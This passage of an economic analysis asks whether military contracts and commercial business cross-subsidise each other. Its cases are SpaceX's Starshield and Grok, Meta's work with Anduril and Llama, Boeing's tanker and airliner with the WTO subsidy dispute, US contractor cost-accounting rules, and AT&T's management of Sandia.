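The US government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, down from 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). SpaceX's federal revenue still rose from about $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion. SpaceX's total revenue for 2025 includes X and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). If almost none of their revenue was federal, the government's share of the older SpaceX businesses' revenue was still about 25%.

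The $3.9 billion comes from both the Pentagon and civilian agencies such as NASA, and SpaceX earns it in all three segments. In 2025 the company launched 11 of the military's 12 medium and heavy national security missions and flew all five US crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. Those missions fall under Space, Starshield falls under Connectivity, and government sales of Grok presumably fall under AI.

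The prospectus gives enough detail to estimate part of the split in federal revenue between segments. About 37% of the Space segment's revenue, or $1.5 billion, came from a category that covers work on government space programs. In Connectivity, government business grew by $1.25 billion in 2024 and by another $193 million in 2025, so it must have been at least $1.44 billion in 2025. Together these make up about three quarters of the federal total, assuming that all the customers were US agencies. Federal money therefore seems to be split fairly evenly between Space, which loses money, and Connectivity, which is very profitable.

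Applying a segment's margin to the whole $3.9 billion shows how little the segment accounts reveal about the profit on it.

| Margin applied | Operating margin in 2025 | Implied profit on federal work |
|---|---|---|
| Space | −16% | −$0.6 billion |
| Connectivity | 39% | $1.5 billion |
| Space without Starship research | 57% | $2.2 billion |

None of these is a reasonable estimate. The first assigns federal customers a share of Starship's cost, although SpaceX also plans to use the rocket for Starlink and orbital data centers. The last assigns them none of it, although some government programs use Starship too. Anyone calculating a margin would first have to decide how to divide that shared cost, then separate the Pentagon's figures from NASA's.

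Another problem is that the Space segment records no revenue for launching Starlink satellites, which accounted for 122 of SpaceX's 165 Falcon flights in 2025. Connectivity takes on the cost of each launch and depreciates it along with the satellites. In effect, Space launches Starlink at cost, with no profit and no contribution to Starship. If Space had charged Starlink $10 million more per launch, with no change to SpaceX's customers or rockets, it would have collected $1.2 billion more and reported a profit instead of a loss. Connectivity would have earned less over the following years.

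### Starshield and the consumer network

SpaceX describes Starshield as a secure, dedicated satellite network for the US government and national security uses. It says it developed the network using what it learned from engineering and operating its commercial satellites. Starshield and the commercial network also share some production costs, and SpaceX launches its own satellites for both.

Starlink's size probably makes Starshield cheaper. When Starlink launches rose from 63 in 2023 to 89 in 2024, SpaceX allocated an additional $99 million of launch operations and overhead to its Connectivity segment, which reduced the cost left in the Space segment. A launch site and its crew cost a lot even when few rockets fly, so frequent flights lower each customer's share. A company that built only military satellites would have to cover those costs alone.

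Starshield shares less with Starlink than a military chatbot shares with its consumer version. A lab can copy a trained model almost for free, but every additional Starshield satellite needs its own materials, assembly and place on a rocket. Much more of Starshield's cost is therefore incremental, so the government's payments would have to be substantial to pass the incremental cost test. They may well be large enough, since SpaceX's government connectivity business, which includes Starshield, brought in at least $1.44 billion in 2025, more than seven times the $200 million ceiling on each AI lab's 2025 agreement.

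The profit SpaceX reports on Starshield depends partly on judgment. Most Starshield revenue comes from fixed-price contracts, and for multiyear work SpaceX records revenue in proportion to the costs it has incurred. Suppose a contract pays $1 billion and SpaceX expects it to cost $600 million. After spending $150 million, SpaceX has completed a quarter of the work by this measure, so it records $250 million of revenue and $100 million of profit. If managers then assign another $200 million of the satellite factory's shared costs to the contract, its expected margin falls from 40% to 20%. The government still pays $1 billion, and the reported cost of Starlink's satellites falls by $200 million.

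SpaceX says it uses significant management judgment to estimate these contracts' total cost, including how to allocate the shared costs of making satellites. It estimates that a one-percentage-point change in the margin on all its contracts of this type, including those for NASA, would have changed its 2025 operating income by about $110 million. As with OpenAI's agreement, the fixed price removes the usual motive for cost shifting, though a high recorded cost could still help SpaceX argue for a higher price next time.

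If Starshield is profitable, some military money may now be helping to pay for Grok. Most critics of military AI worry about the reverse, that consumer products support defense work. SpaceX has not published Starshield's margin, but as an illustration, $1.44 billion of government revenue at Connectivity's average margin would produce about $560 million of operating income, or 9% of the AI segment's 2025 loss.

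Government work also competes with SpaceX's other projects for rockets and engineers. SpaceX warned in its filing that it might put its own orbital computing goals ahead of new government work, Semafor noted. If a military launch delays a commercial project, the delay is part of the cost of the defense business, but it doesn't appear in any segment's accounts.

### What Starshield AI is

The Pentagon's AI platform offers Grok under the name "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". There is little public evidence of a military subsidiary like Google Public Sector, although the name suggests one.

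The business began inside xAI. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI had launched a new division and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government* instead relayed xAI's description of Grok for Government as a suite of products. The glossary in SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus lists the government offering as "xAI Gov", defines Starshield only as a satellite network, and has no entry for Starshield AI.

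The name Starshield AI was in use by the time Grok reached the Pentagon's platform at the end of August. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* described the 2025 contract as one with Starshield AI, although xAI had announced it under its own name. The simplest explanation is that SpaceX rebranded xAI's government business after the merger. A renamed legal entity may hold the contract, but a product name and a news report don't establish that.

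Even if Starshield AI is a legal entity, that would reveal little about who pays for Grok, because SpaceX has published no separate accounts for Starshield AI. The financial boundary between SpaceX's companies can also be weak. X Corp. and X.AI LLC, both subsidiaries, guaranteed SpaceX's $20 billion loan, so each could have had to repay money it did not borrow. The shared name makes the accounts harder to follow, because Starshield's satellite revenue is in the Connectivity segment and Grok is in the AI segment.

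Anthropic's lease puts the market price of the computing that Grok uses at roughly $3,850 per chip per month. If SpaceX set aside 1,000 similar chips for military users when it could have rented them out, it would lose about $46 million a year in rent. The $200 million prototype agreement could cover that loss if the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling within two years. The $0.42 that federal agencies pay for a Grok licence would cover the rent on one chip for less than five minutes.

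### Meta and Anduril

Meta is working on military headsets with a separate company, Anduril. In May 2025, the two companies announced plans for devices that would show soldiers information about the battlefield and let them control drones and other autonomous systems. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, previously founded Oculus, the headset maker that Meta, then called Facebook, bought in 2014.

The partners said in their joint announcement that the products would draw on more than a decade of investment by both companies, and would save the military billions of dollars by using components and technology originally built for commercial customers. They also said that private capital had funded the effort, "without taxpayer support".

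The promised saving is an economy of scope. The statement about taxpayers applies only to the early work. In September 2025 the Army awarded Anduril $159 million to prototype a headset system for soldiers, and the Army would also have to pay for any devices it bought later.

Meta's annual results show how much consumer research there was to reuse. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, had an operating loss of about $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion. It lost more than $80 billion from 2020 through 2025. If Anduril had passed the entire $159 million on to Meta, the money would have covered about three days of the 2025 loss.

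Advertising, not military sales, clearly pays for Meta's headsets. Meta's shareholders ultimately bear the cost, since they would otherwise receive more of the advertising profit. Even after the division's loss, Meta had an operating profit of more than $80 billion in 2025.

Meta spent the money to create a consumer product and would have spent nearly all of it without Anduril, so the spending doesn't show that consumers are subsidising the Army. Under the incremental cost test, there is no subsidy if Anduril pays for what the partnership adds, such as the time of engineers who adapt a display for bright sunlight. A small licence fee might be enough to cover that.

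The announcement did not include a fee, a royalty rate or any other licence terms. Because Anduril is a separate company, a contract should set a price for whatever Meta supplies. That price would be better evidence than SpaceX can offer for a launch it sells to itself, since Anduril has an incentive not to overpay. But while the contract is private, outsiders can't tell whether Meta charges a normal price or accepts a low one to get its technology into the military. Any licence income in Reality Labs' revenue would also be mixed with sales of headsets and glasses.

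### Llama for military use

Meta's Llama is a family of language models whose weights anyone can download under Meta's licence, which is free for nearly all users. Meta's usage policy prohibited military applications, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. It named Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI among the firms that would use or support Llama for this work. Meta later extended access to several US allies, and in September 2025 to NATO and European Union institutions.

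Military use of Llama can pass the incremental cost test, or come very close, even though it brings Meta no revenue. A price of zero would normally fail the test, as the nearly free chatbot licences do, but the agency or its contractor runs Llama on its own machines and pays for the chips and staff. Once Meta has published the weights, another download costs the company almost nothing. Scale AI adapted Llama 3 into a version called Defense Llama, and the cost of that work belongs in Scale's accounts.

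Llama is also a cheap substitute that lowers the military's stand-alone cost, and therefore the most that other labs can charge. The size of this effect depends on how far the free model trails the best commercial ones. That gap may grow for Llama, because Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, a newer model it released in April 2026.

Agencies and contractors can keep running the copies of Llama they already have, whatever Meta does with later models. This gives them more independence than a subscription would, because Meta can't switch off a downloaded model or change how it behaves. The Pentagon had worried about both possibilities with Claude. But Meta also can't see how much the military uses downloaded copies, so even complete accounts from Meta would reveal little about Llama's role in defense work.

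## Boeing and other defense contractors: who paid the shared costs

Boeing has sold closely related aircraft to airlines and the US Air Force since the 1950s, so governments and economists have had decades to work out who paid the shared costs. Military money mattered far more to Boeing than it does to any AI lab, and it almost certainly helped the company build airliners. Nobody has established how much, even though the European Union and the United States fought over the question at the World Trade Organization (WTO) for fifteen years.

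US procurement law also has detailed rules for dividing a contractor's shared costs, mainly to stop contractors from charging the government for commercial work. The rules rarely apply to AI labs, and they do little to address the opposite worry, that the military pays too little.

### A tanker and an airliner from one prototype

In October 1952 Boeing began building a jet prototype called the Dash 80, which first flew in July 1954. Boeing paid for it with its own funds because the design could become a tanker, a military cargo plane or an airliner, according to a history by Air Mobility Command, which runs the US Air Force's transport and tanker fleets. Air & Space Magazine reports that the prototype cost $16 million and that Boeing had no orders for it when it first flew.

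Boeing's "own funds" came largely from the military. After delivering its last Stratocruiser airliner in 1950, the company lived almost entirely on military work. Much of its engineering experience also came from that work. Air & Space Magazine calls the Dash 80 a "logical descendant" of the B-47 and B-52 bombers, whose development the Air Force had paid for. Boeing could use what it had learned about large jets without paying to learn it again.

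The prototype soon won Boeing an order. In November 1953 the Air Force's bomber command had asked for 200 jet tankers. Douglas and Lockheed offered designs on paper, while Boeing had an aircraft. The Air Force urgently needed tankers, so it bought 29 from Boeing. That first order helped Boeing win the rest. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*, General Curtis LeMay argued that a second type of tanker would complicate supply and force crews to train on both. Boeing eventually built 732 of the basic tanker, the KC-135A. The prototype's cost, spread over all of them, was about $22,000 per plane.

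The 707 airliner gained a tested design, a workforce that already knew how to build something similar, and a factory. In July 1955 the Air Force let Boeing build airliners alongside tankers at a government-owned plant in Renton, Washington. The 707 gained less from the tanker's tooling, and Boeing had to pay for much of the airliner's tooling separately. This Day in Aviation points out that the two planes look alike but are structurally different, and Boeing made the airliner's fuselage four inches wider to satisfy the airlines.

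The prototype was a shared cost, like the training of an AI model. Under the incremental cost test, the 707 needed to cover only the costs it added, such as those of its wider fuselage and passenger certification. By that standard, the Air Force wasn't necessarily subsidising airlines. But an airliner manufacturer with no military business would have had to pay for the prototype and years of research on large jets, and it would have had no tanker orders to fall back on if airlines hadn't bought its plane.

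### Fifteen years at the WTO

The EU brought its WTO complaint about US support for Boeing, known as DS353, in June 2005. The United States brought a matching case over European support for Airbus. The EU alleged that Boeing had received $23.7 billion in subsidies from federal, state and local governments, according to Mondaq (2011). The original WTO panel found at least $5.3 billion in subsidies from 1989 to 2006, about half of it from NASA research.

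The panel put NASA's contribution at $2.6 billion, while the EU had claimed about $10 billion. Much of the gap came from the method. The EU assigned Boeing a share of the budgets of NASA's aeronautics programs, whereas the United States started with the payments in Boeing's contracts. A share of a budget can include the wind tunnels and staff time behind a result that Boeing used, but also work that was of no use to Boeing.

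The parties also disagreed about which payments could be subsidies. Under WTO rules, a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government that gives the recipient a benefit. The rules list grants, loans and purchases of goods as possible contributions, but not purchases of services. If the Pentagon was simply buying research from Boeing, its payments might fall outside the rules.

*Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report United States* (Hillman and Reynolds, 2020) describes how the panel and the WTO's Appellate Body treated the different contracts. Boeing kept the patents under all of them, and the government could use the inventions for its own purposes without paying a royalty. The rights to the research data varied by contract.

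| Type of contract | Rights to the data | Original panel | Appellate Body in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA research contracts | Usually open to both sides, sometimes exclusive to Boeing for five years | Subsidy | Subsidy |
| Pentagon "assistance instruments", with shared costs | Exclusive to Boeing for a negotiated period | Subsidy | Subsidy |
| Pentagon procurement contracts | Unlimited rights for the Pentagon | Purchase of services, not a subsidy | No ruling |

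The WTO panel had asked whether each contract mainly benefited Boeing or the government. The Appellate Body rejected that test and compared the NASA contracts and the assistance instruments to joint ventures in which the government supplied something like an investor's capital. It also upheld the finding that the research had given Boeing technologies it needed to launch the 787 when it did, according to TravelDailyNews' *WTO confirms Boeing received billions in illegal subsidies from United States*. The Appellate Body set aside the panel's view of the procurement contracts without substituting its own.

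The EU therefore challenged the procurement contracts again in the dispute over whether the United States had complied with the ruling. The United States said that fewer than 1% of these contracts produced a patentable invention with a possible civil use, and that export controls limited what Boeing could do with military technology. The EU replied with patents from Pentagon-funded work that discussed airliners, and with three examples of Boeing using the research in civil aircraft.

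Patent data give the EU's argument some support. Hillman and Reynolds cite Acosta and colleagues' study of patents from 2002 to 2011. Boeing's applications cited military or mixed-use patents 172 times, and 128 of them, or 74%, were in applications for civilian inventions. However, military and mixed-use patents made up only about 1% of Boeing's filings. Citations also don't show how much money it was worth to Boeing for one invention to draw on another.

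In 2019 the Appellate Body found that the second panel had not weighed this evidence properly. It also found that it lacked the facts to decide for itself whether the Pentagon's procurement contracts subsidised Boeing's airliners, so the WTO never ruled on the question. Hillman and Reynolds call this a failure of the WTO's system for settling disputes.

The EU won the right to impose countermeasures worth about $4.0 billion a year, but that figure is not an estimate of military support. By 2019, the only program still breaking the rules was a Washington State tax break worth roughly $100 million a year, according to a US government statement quoted by Third World Network. In the Airbus case, the United States won the right to impose countermeasures of $7.5 billion a year.

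Even complete records might not have settled the argument over the Pentagon's contracts. Letting Boeing keep the patents while the Pentagon used them free could be a fair bargain if the research had only military uses, but if it also made airliners better, a private investor would have demanded a share of the airliner profits. Hillman and Reynolds add that private contracts may be a poor comparison, because governments sometimes fund research too risky for any private investor.

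To comply with the 2012 ruling, the United States changed some of Boeing's NASA and Pentagon contracts so that the government could also use the resulting inventions commercially. The EU objected that the US government doesn't make airliners and would never use this right. The panel agreed that the change did not withdraw the subsidy.

In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend their tariffs for five years. They also said they intended to fund aircraft research through an open process and to make the results of fully publicly funded research widely available. The suspension's original term ended in July 2026. The US trade office's case page, *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, lists the dispute as pending.

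### Rules for dividing a contractor's costs

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the US government pays what the work actually cost plus a fee. Even many fixed prices start from the contractor's estimate of its costs. A company that also sells to civilians therefore has a motive to shift shared costs onto its government contracts.

The first safeguard is a list of what the government will pay for. Crowell & Moring's *The Risks and Extra Costs of Federal Government Contracting* (2004) warns executives that a company can properly incur a cost on a government contract and still not get it back. An allowable cost must be reasonable and connected to the contract, and the rules exclude some expenses, including interest, entertainment and most lobbying. Excluding interest would matter to an AI company that borrows billions for data centers.

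The Cost Accounting Standards, written by a board that Congress created in 1970, govern how contractors measure their costs and assign them to contracts. They distinguish direct costs, which belong to one contract, from indirect costs, which serve several, and they require contractors to classify similar costs consistently. For example, a contractor can't charge the Air Force directly for the travel of engineers working on an Air Force contract and then put its commercial engineers' travel into an overhead pool that the Air Force helps pay for.

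Investors seem to have expected the standards to make a difference. *Defense Contractor Profit* (Eilert, 2020), a survey of research on the industry, describes Grace Pownall's study of the share prices of 88 defense contractors from 1968 to 1970. The shares fell while regulators debated whether uniform standards were needed, which Pownall took as a sign that investors thought contractors had been overcharging. The shares recovered once the debate turned to what the standards should contain, perhaps because investors concluded that the rules would be mild.

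The rules also let the government pay for some research it never ordered. A contractor can treat its own research as an indirect cost and spread that cost over all its business, including commercial work. The government then pays a share through its cost-based military contracts. For major contractors, the research must be of potential interest to the Pentagon. The military can therefore help pay for a new technology years before it buys the product.

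This would make a large difference to an AI lab. If the invented firm had a cost-reimbursement contract, counted its training run as its own research, and divided that cost in proportion to each line's own costs, the military would owe 16.1 instead of the 8 it paid.

### How a company gains by wasting labor

Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, showed that a common rule for dividing overhead gave contractors a reason to waste money. Contractors usually divided overhead, such as a factory's heating or a chief executive's salary, in proportion to direct labor, the wages of people working on a particular product. A company could therefore move overhead onto a contract by using more labor on it.

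In Rogerson's example, a company makes one defense product and one commercial product. Each needs $100 of labor, and the company has $300 of overhead. Each product therefore carries $150 of overhead and costs $250. The government pays whatever the defense product costs, while the market sets the price of the commercial product, assumed to be $250 in the table. The company then spends $100 on defense workers it doesn't need. The last row extends the example to $200 of unneeded labor.

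| Unneeded defense labor | Overhead charged to defense | Price the government pays | Overhead left for the commercial product | Company profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $150 | $250 | $150 | $0 |
| $100 | $200 | $400 | $100 | $50 |
| $200 | $225 | $525 | $75 | $75 |

By wasting $100, the company collects $150 more from the government. Defense work now uses two-thirds of the labor, so it carries two-thirds of the overhead. The same arithmetic works for any such company. If D is defense labor, C is commercial labor and O is fixed overhead, the government pays:

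D + O × D / (D + C)

One more dollar of defense labor raises that payment by 1 + O × C / (D + C)². With the figures above, the first wasted dollar brings in $1.75, and each later dollar slightly less.

Rogerson estimated the effect from the accounts of four major aerospace contractors. An extra dollar of labor on a well-funded contract with no competing supplier brought in between $1.20 and $1.44. The figure in the example is higher because all overhead there is fixed and revenue from other sales doesn't depend on cost. In practice, some overhead grows with the workforce, and a contractor's other work may include more contracts priced on cost.

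A contractor can waste money through choices that look like ordinary business decisions. It could put off automating a defense production line, or make a part itself when a subcontractor would be cheaper. Either choice keeps more labor on the contract. Auditors can confirm that the company paid the workers, but it is much harder to prove that it should have bought a machine instead.

This kind of overhead shifting hurts the government, but it isn't a cross-subsidy in Faulhaber's sense, because commercial customers still pay $250, far more than the $100 their product adds to the company's costs. The gain goes to shareholders. A contractor with no commercial line can have the same incentive, since it could move overhead from a competitively bid defense contract to one with no rival bidders.

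How a company divides its overhead matters as much as the incentive. An AI lab that divided overhead by computing time instead of labor would have a reason to run more computing than necessary on a contract that reimbursed its costs.

### Looking for cost shifting in the accounts

Rogerson showed that contractors had a motive but did not show that they acted on it. In an article published the same year, Jacob Thomas and Samuel Tung looked for evidence in pension plans. They compared how much defense contractors and purely commercial companies contributed to their plans, and examined how the contractors' contributions related to their defense revenue. Fernando (2021), in *Economic Moat*, describes two strategies Thomas and Tung considered. A company could move employees between the plans of its defense and commercial divisions, or change the timing of its contributions.

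A contractor could profit from the timing of its pension contributions. Suppose it contributes an extra $10 million while the government reimburses 80% of its labor costs, so the government covers $8 million. Years later, when the government reimburses only 30%, the company uses the surplus to contribute $10 million less than it otherwise would, and loses only $3 million in reimbursement. It comes out $5 million ahead, before any investment returns.

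Thomas and Tung found that contractors tended to overfund their pension plans while employees were working on defense contracts. The incentive to overfund was weaker for companies that sold only to the government, because they had no commercial business to benefit. The Cost Accounting Standards Board was still concerned about surpluses in 1995, when it noted in the Federal Register how many contractors had overfunded plans. Good investment returns can also create a surplus, so a surplus alone doesn't show that a company was shifting costs. Thomas and Tung did not test whether the practice produced unusually high profits.

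Frank Lichtenberg compared the profits of companies that did some government work with those of companies that did none, using data on almost 9,300 industry segments from 1983 to 1989. Government contractors earned 68% to 82% more for each dollar of assets. Companies that got an average of 84% of their sales from the government earned nearly three times as much as non-contractors. Lichtenberg also found that contractors used less capital the more government work they did, as Rogerson had predicted.

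Return on assets can make a defense contractor look more profitable than it is, because contractors often use plant and equipment that the government owns. If two companies each make $10 million, but one owns $100 million of equipment and the other owns $50 million and borrows the rest from the Air Force, the second company's return is twice as high. Borrowing equipment could also explain why contractors seemed to use less of their own capital.

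A Pentagon review found that defense work was about as profitable as commercial work in the 1970s and more profitable from 1980 to 1983. In 1986 Congress's auditors objected that the review had counted inventory as the contractors' own even where the government had already paid for it. They concluded that defense work had been substantially more profitable than commercial work from 1975 to 1983.

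The strongest evidence against cost shifting as the cause of high profits comes from McGowan and Vendrzyk (2002), in *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry*. They sorted the divisions of 104 defense contractors into government, commercial and mixed, and reasoned that managers could shift costs most easily inside a mixed division. They also compared 1984–1989, when competition for defense contracts was low, with 1994–1998, when it was higher.

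In the 1980s the unusual profits were in the government divisions, not the mixed ones. By the late 1990s returns in the government divisions had fallen, and the three groups no longer differed significantly. Being among the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors made no difference in either period. McGowan and Vendrzyk concluded that weak competition was a more likely explanation for the unusual profits than accounting.

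Rogerson's example supports their reasoning. In it, the government pays exactly what the defense product costs, so that product never makes a profit. All the gain appears in the commercial product, which now carries less overhead. If overhead shifting had been the main source of contractors' profits, commercial or mixed divisions should have looked unusually profitable, and they did not. However, companies decide how to divide their business into segments. This method would also miss any costs shifted between two contracts inside a government division.

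The studies disagree less about what contractors did than about how it affected profits. Contractors may well have overfunded their pensions and kept too many workers on defense contracts without earning much from either. Lichtenberg's results show that contractors made more money, but McGowan and Vendrzyk better explain why.

Research by Chen and Gunny in 2014 again supported the cost-shifting explanation. They studied listed US companies with federal contracts from 2005 to 2010. In years when a company had a cost-reimbursement contract, it reported higher profits and spent more on research, sales and administration. The link with profits was weaker where the Cost Accounting Standards applied. The extra spending is not necessarily padding, because governments use such contracts for experimental work, which might also explain the additional research.

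Chen and Gunny's study is the most relevant of these to AI labs, because research is the labs' largest shared cost. In one of their examples, a company spends $100 million on research, of which $20 million is for the government, but bills the government for $25 million. Its published accounts still show $100 million in research spending, so an outsider could not detect the $5 million shift.

### Public money and private research

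Defense money could also affect how much companies spend on their own research. It might displace private spending, either because a company lets the government pay for research it would have done anyway or because the government hires scientists the companies wanted. It might instead encourage private spending by giving companies new ideas to develop or by paying for a laboratory that makes the next project cheaper.

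Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on industries in several rich countries and on individual companies in France. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used changes in predicted defense research spending. These changes depend largely on wars and politics and much less on an industry's commercial prospects.

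In an earlier version of their paper, Moretti and colleagues reported that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. In an industry with $100 million of public research and $400 million of private research, another $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $20 million to $24 million. Private research in the same industry in other countries also rose. The extra private research resulting from defense spending increased productivity.

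This is good evidence that public defense research doesn't generally replace private research. It doesn't show who paid the shared costs, since a company may spend more of its own money because a military contract gave it a free head start. The result also has little bearing on today's AI labs, because their known military revenue is tiny compared with their research budgets.

### Why the rules rarely apply to AI labs

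The labs' 2025 prototype agreements with the Pentagon were Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards. The Pentagon can use this kind of agreement for a prototype if a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part. A company generally counts as nontraditional if, for at least the past year, it has not worked on a contract fully covered by the standards. A lab that avoids fully covered contracts therefore remains eligible for agreements exempt from the standards. Where the price is fixed, as in OpenAI's agreement, the lab has little motive to shift costs anyway.

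The National Interest's *Rethinking Profit Policy In Defense Acquisition* explains that the Pentagon can buy commercial products at market prices without requiring the seller to have a government-approved accounting system or certify its costs. This exemption also covers products "of a type" sold commercially, even if they are slightly modified for military use. A version of ChatGPT for office work easily fits that description. A model trained to help select targets is a harder case because no civilian buys anything like it, so there is no market price for comparison.

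The case for these exemptions is that full cost rules deter good suppliers. A company that gets 0.2% of its revenue from the Pentagon would have to track its engineers' hours by contract, sort its expenses into allowable and unallowable ones, and let government auditors inspect its books, and it could face penalties for mistakes. Many companies would rather not sell to the military at all. The Pentagon's 2001 handbook on commercial purchases argued that an attractive buyer gets better suppliers and better terms. For software with millions of paying customers, the market price is also decent evidence that the Pentagon isn't overpaying.

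That protection is weaker when only one company makes the product. The watchdog group POGO cites a study by congressional auditors of spare parts the Pentagon bought under commercial pricing. Among frequently ordered parts, 14% rose in price by 50% or more in 1998, compared with 8% in 1995. Prices can rise for good reasons, such as a small production run, but without cost records the Pentagon had little way to tell whether the increases were justified. AI labs currently compete hard for military work, so they have less room to raise prices than the sole maker of an aircraft part.

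Recent changes have widened the exemptions. In April 2025 an executive order directed the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and Other Transaction agreements. A defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 raised the minimum contract size for the Cost Accounting Standards from $2.5 million to $35 million, the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million, and the threshold for certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million. A contract worth $200 million, the ceiling of each lab's 2025 agreement, would still exceed all of these limits, so those agreements are exempt because of their legal form, not their size.

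Applying the full rules to the labs would show the Pentagon much more clearly what military AI costs. But the government's auditors would look for overcharging, so they would find little to object to in a lab that sold its models for less than they cost to run. The cost records would also stay confidential, so ChatGPT's subscribers and OpenAI's investors would learn nothing from them.

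## AT&T: separate accounts and separate subsidiaries under a regulator

AT&T ran a telephone monopoly, a leading industrial laboratory and large military programs inside one group of companies, the Bell System. Twenty-two operating companies provided local telephone service, and Western Electric made the equipment. Bell Labs, which AT&T and Western Electric owned jointly, did the research.

From 1949 to 1993 AT&T also managed a nuclear weapons laboratory without taking a fee or a profit. This made it clear that AT&T earned nothing directly from the laboratory, but the two still shared staff, patents and know-how. Meanwhile the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, tried to stop telephone customers from paying for the industry's newer businesses. Its rules separated regulated services from unregulated ones, not civilian work from military work,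 but they are useful here because the FCC tried both separate subsidiaries and separate accounts, and Congress's auditors examined how well it could enforce them.

### A weapons laboratory without a fee

Bell Labs and Western Electric worked on missiles and on SAGE, a network of radars and computers for air defense. According to a 1964 handbook for new managers at Western Electric, the company's two major goals were to improve the Bell System's communications and to help the government with defense and space.

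In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted an industrial company to run Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico that engineered and assembled bombs. President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, to ask for the company's help (Furman, 1988, *Contracting in the National Interest*). Wilson agreed but insisted that AT&T receive no profit or fee, partly because profiting from weapons risked bad publicity.

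General James McCormack of the AEC would have preferred to pay a fee, because the AEC could then criticize AT&T's work and make it "pay for blunders". Western Electric's negotiator refused.

Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital, which Sandia invested in savings bonds. The government owned the buildings and furnishings, and Sandia paid its bills from a government bank account. Furman repeats a story that in 1979 staff showed a visiting US marshal a box containing the corporation's only asset, a $1,000 bond. The contract reimbursed all of Sandia's costs, except where controlling officers had acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct.

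An outsider who read the contract could therefore be fairly sure that AT&T collected no fee and that telephone customers did not pay Sandia's bills. If the reimbursement covered the cost of everyone AT&T lent to the laboratory, Sandia's revenue equalled its incremental cost. That is just enough to pass Faulhaber's test, but it contributes nothing to shared costs.

The main shared cost was that of building know-how. The AEC wanted the skills that Western Electric and Bell Labs had built up largely through telephone work. AT&T had 14 of its people at Sandia in November 1949, about 70 by April 1953, and 13 in 1987, when Sandia had 8,200 employees. They were few but included many of the top managers. Seven of Sandia's presidents had come from Bell Labs and two from Western Electric. Reimbursing such a manager's salary does not cover the cost of the manager's years of training, or of delaying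 the work the manager would otherwise have done.

Western Electric also let the government use its patents free of charge in Sandia's atomic weapons work, and the government gave AT&T a free licence to government-owned patents from Sandia.

The contract may also have helped AT&T with a lawsuit. In January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, while the AEC wanted AT&T for Sandia precisely because the company combined research with manufacturing. Wilson asked for assurances that the contract would not count against AT&T in court. According to a memo in Wilson's files, the AEC's chairman then hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the suit. The memo is weak evidence of a bargain because it is one side's record of a hint, and the government later refused AT&T's request to postpone the case. Furman, whose history Sandia published, concludes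 that AT&T had little to gain except good will.

The fee AT&T gave up was probably modest. Lockheed Martin, which managed Sandia after AT&T, had a fee of $15.9 million for fiscal 1999, about 1% of the $1.5 billion budget, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Lockheed Martin and DOE agree to new Sandia National Labs operations contract*. Keeping Western Electric would have been worth far more to AT&T than 1% of Sandia's budget. The no-profit term also applied only to Sandia, so it doesn't show what Western Electric earned on missiles.

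### The Pentagon and the 1956 decree

The antitrust suit accused AT&T of monopolizing telephone equipment. It sought to make AT&T sell Western Electric, and to make Western Electric give up its half of Bell Labs. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983), the court opinion on AT&T's later breakup, recounts that AT&T turned to the military for help. In February 1952 the head of Bell Labs asked the defense secretary to help suspend the case until the Korean War ended, but the attorney general refused to suspend it.

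The company did better under President Eisenhower. In June 1953 the new attorney general told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Soon afterward, the new defense secretary sent the attorney general a letter, drafted by AT&T, saying that separating Western Electric would break up an organization that critical defense projects depended on.

The two sides settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. The judge heard no testimony and decided no disputed facts, according to *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (D.N.J. 1981). AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it agreed to sell only regulated communications services and to limit Western Electric to making the kinds of equipment the Bell System used.

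The decree exempted work for the federal government, so AT&T could keep building missiles and running Sandia even though it could not sell computers to banks. Defense was therefore one of the few large markets outside telephones where the group could still sell what its laboratory invented.

It is hard to say how much the Pentagon's support affected the outcome, because the attorney general wanted to end the case before the defense secretary's letter arrived. If that support was decisive, AT&T's defense work gave its telephone business a very large benefit that would not appear in any division of costs. In Anthropic's dispute seventy years later, the Pentagon's hostility threatened commercial sales, and AT&T's case suggests that the Pentagon's support can help a company's commercial business just as much.

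### What the free patents did

The decree also required AT&T to license its patents to anyone who applied. Licences to existing patents were free, while later patents carried a reasonable royalty. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that a company that wanted the free licences had to offer AT&T licences to its own patents at a reasonable fee.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured how much other inventors built on the Bell patents after the decree. They compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies, which the decree did not affect, because inventors might have built more on older patents in those years even without it.

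In the 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the decree increased follow-on innovation based on Bell patents by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

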